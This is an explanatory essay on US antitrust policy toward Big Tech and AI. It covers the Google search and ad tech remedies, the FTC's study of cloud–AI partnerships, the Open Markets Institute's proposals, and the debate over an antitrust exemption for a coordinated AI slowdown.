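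Credit for the inherited cases is divided. Trump's first Justice Department chose the legal theory of the search case, and Kanter's division took it to trial in 2023 and won. In the Meta case, a judge dismissed the original complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had barely supported its claim about Meta's market share. Khan's FTC filed a more detailed complaint that August, and it survived. By the 2025 trial, TikTok had become a major competitor, and Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly. The FTC had approved the purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, so the defeat reflects the delay in suing as much as it reflects Khan's theories.

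The FTC's challenges to Meta's purchase of Within and Microsoft's purchase of Activision were closer to the school's programme. Khan wanted to stop dominant companies from entering young markets through acquisitions. In the Within case, the judge accepted that eliminating a potential competitor can be illegal, but found too little evidence that Meta would have built its own fitness app. In the Activision case, Microsoft had promised in writing to keep the shooting game *Call of Duty* on Sony's PlayStation for ten years, which made it hard for the FTC to defend its prediction that Microsoft would withhold the game.

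The FTC's suit against Amazon is more conventional than its origins suggest. Moss says Khan's student article about Amazon inspired the suit, and that the FTC is still struggling to define the market. The FTC alleges that Amazon buries the listings of merchants who charge less on other sites, which keeps prices high across the internet. Judges can assess that claim under the consumer welfare standard, and the complaint does not depend on the article's theory of predatory pricing. Once she had to win in court, Khan seems to have relied mostly on the law she had criticised.

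### Google search and the arrival of AI

In 2021 alone, Google paid Apple, Samsung, mobile carriers and others more than $26 billion to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. People rarely change a default, so rivals get fewer searches and less data about what users click, which makes it harder for them to improve their results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these contracts to maintain illegal monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results.

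That November, Kanter's division asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and share data broadly. The Justice Department still sought the sale of Chrome in Trump's second term. Mehta rejected the sale in September 2025 and ordered six years of conduct remedies. Google may not make exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome or its AI assistant, Gemini. It must share parts of its search index, and some data on how people use search, with qualified competitors. It may still pay to be the default, but Mehta later limited those contracts to one year.

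Mehta wrote that the rise of generative AI had changed the course of the case. Witnesses at the 2023 trial had hardly treated chatbots as a threat to Google, but by the 2025 remedies hearing millions of people were asking ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Mehta described the task of choosing remedies as having to "gaze into a crystal ball". He thought AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google as no conventional search company had for decades, which he saw as a reason for restraint. But he also worried that Google might use the same kind of default deals to dominate AI, so he extended the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini and allowed AI companies to qualify for Google's data.

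Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the opposite of what Mehta expected has since happened. Google has put its own AI into search, where it already has the users. Mehta was right that chatbots compete for some of the same questions, but a monopolist can use its monopoly to win the next market, which is why the ban on exclusive Gemini deals matters so much.

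Kanter's division had also asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search. The main stake was in Anthropic, and the FTC was then separately studying that company's ties to Google. Anthropic objected that it would lose a major investor while its richest competitors kept theirs. In March 2025 Trump's Justice Department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments, so Mehta never had to decide whether to force a sale.

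Both sides have appealed. Government lawyers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want a ban on paying for defaults, arguing that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The DOJ and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

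### Google ad tech

When someone opens a news article, software called an ad server chooses the advertisement for each space on the page, and an exchange auctions the space to advertisers. Google owns the leading products in both markets, an ad server called DFP and an exchange called AdX, which keeps about a fifth of what advertisers pay. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together by requiring publishers to use DFP if they wanted live bids from AdX. She rejected a further claim about the networks advertisers use to buy space.

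The DOJ asked for a break-up in stages. Google would have had to sell AdX within a year and publish the code DFP uses to make its final choice of advertisement. If competition still did not return, Google would also have had to sell the rest of DFP. Brinkema rejected all of this on 2 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

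In Montoya's account of the opinion, Brinkema thought a split would be complex and burdensome, that conduct rules could do the same job, and that courts do not normally order divestitures for unlawful tying. She counted the lack of a committed buyer for AdX against the government, although interested companies had testified that they would need to examine the business first. She also thought AI might threaten the growth of display advertising on the open web. The DOJ had shown that Google tended to invent a new tactic whenever it gave up an old one, but Brinkema replied that courts don't impose structural remedies to provide "certainty" that a monopolist will lose its incentive to break the law.

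The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless announced "substantial relief". Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers collect bids from many exchanges, and must send AdX's live bids to competing ad servers. Google's tool for advertisers may no longer bid in ways that favour Google's exchange. The court also rejected Google's argument that a monopolisation remedy should not aim to end a monopoly. That could help the government in later cases, although it didn't get the break-up it wanted in this one. The department said it was still considering its options.

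These rules will last six years and leave out much of the advertising business, including mobile apps, social media and streaming television. When the two sides filed a joint draft of the final judgment on 2 October, they still disagreed about deadlines, data rights and the powers of the court's monitor, according to Rijo (2026) in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. In the search case, too, Google has accused enforcers of demanding more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Neo-Brandeisians prefer break-ups because of long disputes over compliance like these.

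### Were the judges cowards?

Lynn wrote in September 2026 that history would recognise the two Google decisions as acts of cowardice. He stood by this in an October interview, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026). He said the judges had written strong rulings against Google and then "chickened out" when they had to act on them. He had some sympathy for two people deciding alone what to do with "the biggest corporation in human history", amid a public debate he thinks Google had shaped.

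Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, blamed the government's poor preparation in an interview. He said that enforcers concentrate on proving a violation and hope the remedy will follow. When Google said that separating its systems was nearly impossible, the government lacked the engineers to show otherwise. He pointed out that Google also advertises Gemini as excellent at programming, so the government could have asked why rewriting the code would take so long.

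Kshirsagar's explanation is better supported. Lynn has no evidence of the judges' motives, and the judges had legal reasons for caution. In 2001 the appeals court above Mehta threw out an order to break up Microsoft and told judges to look for a clear causal link between a company's illegal conduct and its market power before ordering a split. Lynn went on to agree with "basically everything" Kshirsagar had said. He added that Kanter's team might have done better in the remedies phase than the Trump Justice Department, which he called chaotic. That might explain the ad tech result, but Kanter's division had designed the Chrome request that Mehta rejected. Even a brave judge could have refused a break-up if the government failed to show how it would work.

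Lynn also said that ten years ago people laughed at the idea of suing Google, let alone winning, and that the litigation has since tied the company down like Gulliver and kept it from disruptive takeovers. His point about the early skepticism is fair, but the claim about takeovers is doubtful, because in March 2025 Google agreed to buy the cloud-security company Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition ever, and the DOJ cleared the deal that November. The findings may also help other plaintiffs. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are citing the ad tech ruling in their suit against Google, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

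### Did tougher enforcement work?

The agencies are "0-3" in seeking to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with the Amazon and Apple trials still to come. Merger enforcement is harder to judge because there is no record of the deals that executives never propose.

Moss compared five administrations using the agencies' annual reports to Congress, measuring enforcement as a share of the mergers they cleared. Biden's enforcers had the highest rate of abandoned deals and the lowest rate of settlements. They also sued to block mergers at the highest rate in 30 years, but won just under 65 percent of those cases, compared with 80 percent under Obama. She credits them with slowing consolidation and lists several hospital mergers that companies dropped under FTC pressure. But she thinks nearly any administration would have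 fought the biggest deals they stopped in court, such as the merger of grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons.

A lower win rate doesn't prove that the strategy failed. An agency that wins six of ten merger challenges has a lower rate than one that wins four of five, but it blocks more mergers and may deter others. Khan's defenders can reasonably count the deterred deals as successes if those deals would have done harm. Moss replies that lost cases become precedents, so companies may try similar deals and later enforcers may hesitate to stop them even with better evidence.

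Deterrence can also stop deals that should go ahead. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 under pressure from the FTC and the European Commission. Moss says regulators overlooked the new competitors in that market and iRobot's weak finances. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Nobody can know whether Amazon would have used the purchase to disadvantage competing brands on its site, but the intervention did not preserve iRobot as an independent competitor.

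She also complains that the focus on technology drew attention away from things people were struggling to afford. Between 2021 and 2024 the rate of abandoned mergers was 8 points below the all-industry average in food processing, grocery shops and petrol stations, 6 points below in insurance, and 2 points above in hospitals. The lower rates fit her argument but don't settle it, since companies in those industries may have proposed fewer harmful mergers. Consumers did get something from the campaign against Big Tech. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle a suit Khan's FTC had brought over how it signed people up for Prime. But that was a consumer-protection case, which didn't need a new theory of monopoly.

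In July 2026 Moss proposed that Congress write the consumer welfare standard into law, defined broadly enough to cover quality, choice and innovation as well as price. She would also reduce the burden of proof on plaintiffs, require merged companies to show that customers had received the promised savings, and have each agency specialise in whole industries, such as food or healthcare. She rejects the neo-Brandeisians' fixed limits on size, but her proposed presumption against vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of a supply chain, would go further than Khan and Kanter's final guidelines.

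## What did the agencies do about AI firms, and what does Lynn's institute want now?

Khan and Kanter mostly asked questions about AI deals, and left office without bringing an antitrust case over one. Their most thorough effort was a Section 6(b) study, in which the FTC compels companies to supply information for a report without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the agency sent orders to two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to three cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power. The companies supplied information until September. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office.

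AI developers need these partners because training models is expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few investors can supply both the money and the computers, and the three in the study were also building their own AI models, so they were competing with the developers they supplied. Khan had described the same conflict of interest at Amazon.

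### What the cloud providers got for their money

Press reports and company statements had already revealed the size of the deals.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the developer reportedly promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the last $4 billion invested |
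| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The companies' internal documents gave details of the terms, although the FTC blacked out many of them and often did not name the company it was describing. The providers received equity or rights to profits, and in several cases a share of the developer's revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.

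The deals gave the cloud providers some influence, but less than a takeover would have. At least one provider had a right to be consulted, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and could not release a new model to its own customers first.

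FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for an AI developer's promise to spend much of an investment on the investor's own cloud. In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a developer, which promises to buy $800 million of computing from the provider. Supplying that computing costs the provider $500 million.

net outlay = $1,000 million − $800 million + $500 million = $700 million

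If the developer fails and its shares become worthless, the provider loses $700 million instead of $1 billion. It has also reported $800 million in cloud sales that were paid for with its own money. The deal leaves the developer $200 million for salaries, data or another company's servers, and competing cloud providers cannot bid for the other $800 million.

The saving depends on whether the provider had another buyer. If somebody else would have paid $800 million for the same computing, the provider would have made its $300 million profit anyway, and the investment puts the full $1 billion at risk. AI chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, so providers may often have had other buyers. One provider noted that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing power or use it internally. That protects the money spent on data centres but not the money spent on shares.

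One provider had said publicly that separate teams handled investments and cloud contracts. In the documents, several of the companies appeared to see the two as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership.

### Three risks and a dissent

Staff worried that the partnerships could restrict access to computing power and skilled engineers. A provider that owns part of one developer has a reason to limit sales to other developers. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips briefly and could not sign long contracts. This shows a shortage, and perhaps that big customers came first, but not that anyone withheld chips to hurt a competitor.

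They also worried about switching costs, meaning the time and money it takes to move to another provider. Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses raise those costs. So do technical differences, since software written for Amazon's AI chips has to be rewritten for anyone else's. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

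The best-documented risk was access to sensitive information. One provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Some companies placed engineers inside their partner's teams, and one called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

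Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they said their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They did not define a market, and their evidence came only from the five companies. To judge the effect on competition, they would also have needed facts from others, such as competing cloud providers and the startups that could not get chips.

Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner and soon to be FTC chair, supported publication but objected to the section on risks. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which his colleague Melissa Holyoak joined, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or "read it with tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the Big Tech companies, and that the FTC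 should keep them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers.

Ferguson was right that the staff had shown no harm to competition. But "speculation" is too dismissive a word for the passages on sensitive information, which are based on the companies' own accounts of what they were receiving and why they wanted it. It is unclear whether the developers lost anything by sharing this information that they had not knowingly traded for money and computing power.

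### The other inquiries, and the partnerships since

In June 2024 the two agencies divided up the rest of the industry, with the DOJ taking the chipmaker Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. Later that year the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud computing, software licensing and AI. Neither inquiry had produced a lawsuit by the end of Biden's term. Ferguson's FTC kept the Microsoft investigation going, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors.

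Khan and Kanter also signed a joint statement with the heads of the UK and EU competition authorities in July 2024. They warned that a few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that AI requires, and that big companies could use partnerships and investments to steer the market without buying other firms. The statement created no new powers. By March 2025 the UK authority had examined all three partnerships and concluded that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

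The partnerships then changed in ways that the FTC staff had not expected. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, which it gave up that October. Under the October agreement, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which agreed the following February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing. Google kept its stake in Anthropic after the Justice Department dropped its demand for a sale.

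The developers were less tied to one provider than the staff had feared, probably because they needed more computing power than any one company could supply, but circular spending grew enormously. A developer with three cloud providers as shareholders can use competition among them to get better terms. A new developer still has to raise money from the same few companies or get computing power some other way.

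### What Lynn's institute wants

While the partnerships were still new, the Open Markets Institute argued in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) that large AI systems strengthen Big Tech's hold on search and cloud computing. That November, FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya gave the keynote at an event Open Markets held with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. According to AI Now's *The AI Supply Chain*, Bedoya said big technology companies own or control most of what it takes to dominate AI, from chips to the products people use. In 2024 Open Markets and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, which covers particular anticompetitive practices and how governments could stop them.

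Most of the programme uses existing law. In *AI and Market Concentration*, von Thun, Radsch and Nie want governments to block harmful partnerships as well as mergers, order companies to sell businesses where necessary, and require AI models from different companies to work together. They also want governments to enforce privacy, copyright and labour law against AI companies.

Their most ambitious proposal is to regulate cloud computing as a public utility. A cloud provider would have to serve all customers on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, and could not use its control of computing power to favour its own AI products. Khan had suggested much the same for Amazon in her 2017 article.

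This would directly address the fear that providers will withhold chips from competing developers. It would also probably outlaw deals like the one in which Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and Microsoft might not have built that machine for everybody. Equal terms also wouldn't end a shortage. If a provider has chips for ten customers and a hundred apply, somebody has to choose who gets them. An auction would give the chips to the richest developers, while a queue would leave important projects waiting behind trivial ones. Regulators have handled such problems with electricity and railways, but those industries don't replace their main equipment every few years.

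In 2026 the institute turned to AI agents, programs that do tasks such as shopping and booking for people. In June it published *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* by its senior fellow Sally Hubbard, which argues that policymakers should either make agents work for their users or make sure users know when an agent is working for a company. In November it published a second report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, on the danger that a few companies will control the agents most people use.

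George Colville, one of its authors, warned in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) that a dominant agent could charge merchants high commissions, recommend whoever pays most, and use what it knows about each customer to set individual prices. It could also decide what news people see. The established companies have a head start because their agents can draw on products people already use, including 29 from Google and 18 from Microsoft.

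Colville accepts that these risks are smaller if people can easily change agents. They have a choice for now, since he says six large companies have released personal agents since the middle of 2026. An agent that compares every shop on the web could even weaken an older monopoly, because merchants would no longer need a good position in Amazon's listings. But this choice may not last. An agent that has a person's email, calendar and payment details is harder to leave than a search engine, and Google became dominant in search even though changing to a competitor took only a few clicks. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive deals for Gemini addresses only part of this problem, because Google can put Gemini into its own products without a contract.

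The institute opposes government equity stakes in AI companies, which it called "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) of 17 November.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

In September 2026 Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors agree to slow down. He warned that in as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. AI companies then took the request to Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

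The safety argument is that AI is improving faster than researchers can learn to control it or governments can write rules for it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and changes little, because its competitors carry on. The companies might all accept a delay that none would choose alone. An article on the legal site Lawfare says a coordinated pause is possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

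Cartels work the same way, since every seller would like higher prices but none can raise them alone. Judges condemn price-fixing without asking whether it did any good, but they assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not fit easily into that calculation. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful.

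A lawsuit filed within weeks of Amodei's call accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already agreed to slow down, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers' theory is simple, since anyone paying the same monthly fee for slower progress gets less for it. Proving an agreement will be harder, because chief executives can publicly call for a slowdown, and companies can lobby together for an exemption, without having agreed to do anything.

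Ferguson gave his personal view on 15 September without naming Anthropic. Godoy reported him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the regulation would keep new competitors out. A slowdown alone is a poor way to protect a lead, since companies outside the agreement can use the time to catch up, but it works well if the government also imposes rules that only the leaders can afford to follow.

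Lynn's institute was also critical of the request. Its analyst Daniel Hanley and his co-author Arnav Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published by the *Washington Monthly* on 7 October. They didn't object to companies discussing safety, and proposed a structure for those talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Their criticism fits Lynn's older complaint that dominant companies govern people without their consent, because a private agreement would let a few executives decide how fast an important technology develops and when the slowdown ends. But a company that wants protection from competitors can still be right that the technology is dangerous, so doubts about its motives don't rebut the safety argument.

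Many antitrust specialists think the companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the dispute suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about the issue and found almost no support for a special law. The most common answer was that the agencies should issue guidance. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the main developers had already shown they were not motivated by safety.

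In December 2024, Khan's FTC and Kanter's division withdrew the agencies' general guidance on cooperation between competitors and did not replace it. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. A separate Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty discourages useful safety work, and that the agencies should restore and update their guidance even if Congress does nothing. The neo-Brandeisians therefore helped create some of the uncertainty that the companies now cite.

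A company can also describe its plan to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, recommended this route for a group of AI companies cooperating on cyber defence, to keep the group from becoming "a front for an illegal cartel". A letter would suit companies that want to share safety tests or warn each other about attacks. It would be less useful for a pause, because customers could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

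The companies therefore have a reasonable argument that current law does not safely permit a joint slowdown, even if it permits most other safety work. But they do not necessarily need an exemption, because Congress could require every developer above a certain size to slow down, which would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary. Such a law would satisfy Lynn's demand that governments rather than corporations make these decisions, but it could create the barriers to entry that worry Ferguson if Congress set the size threshold too low.
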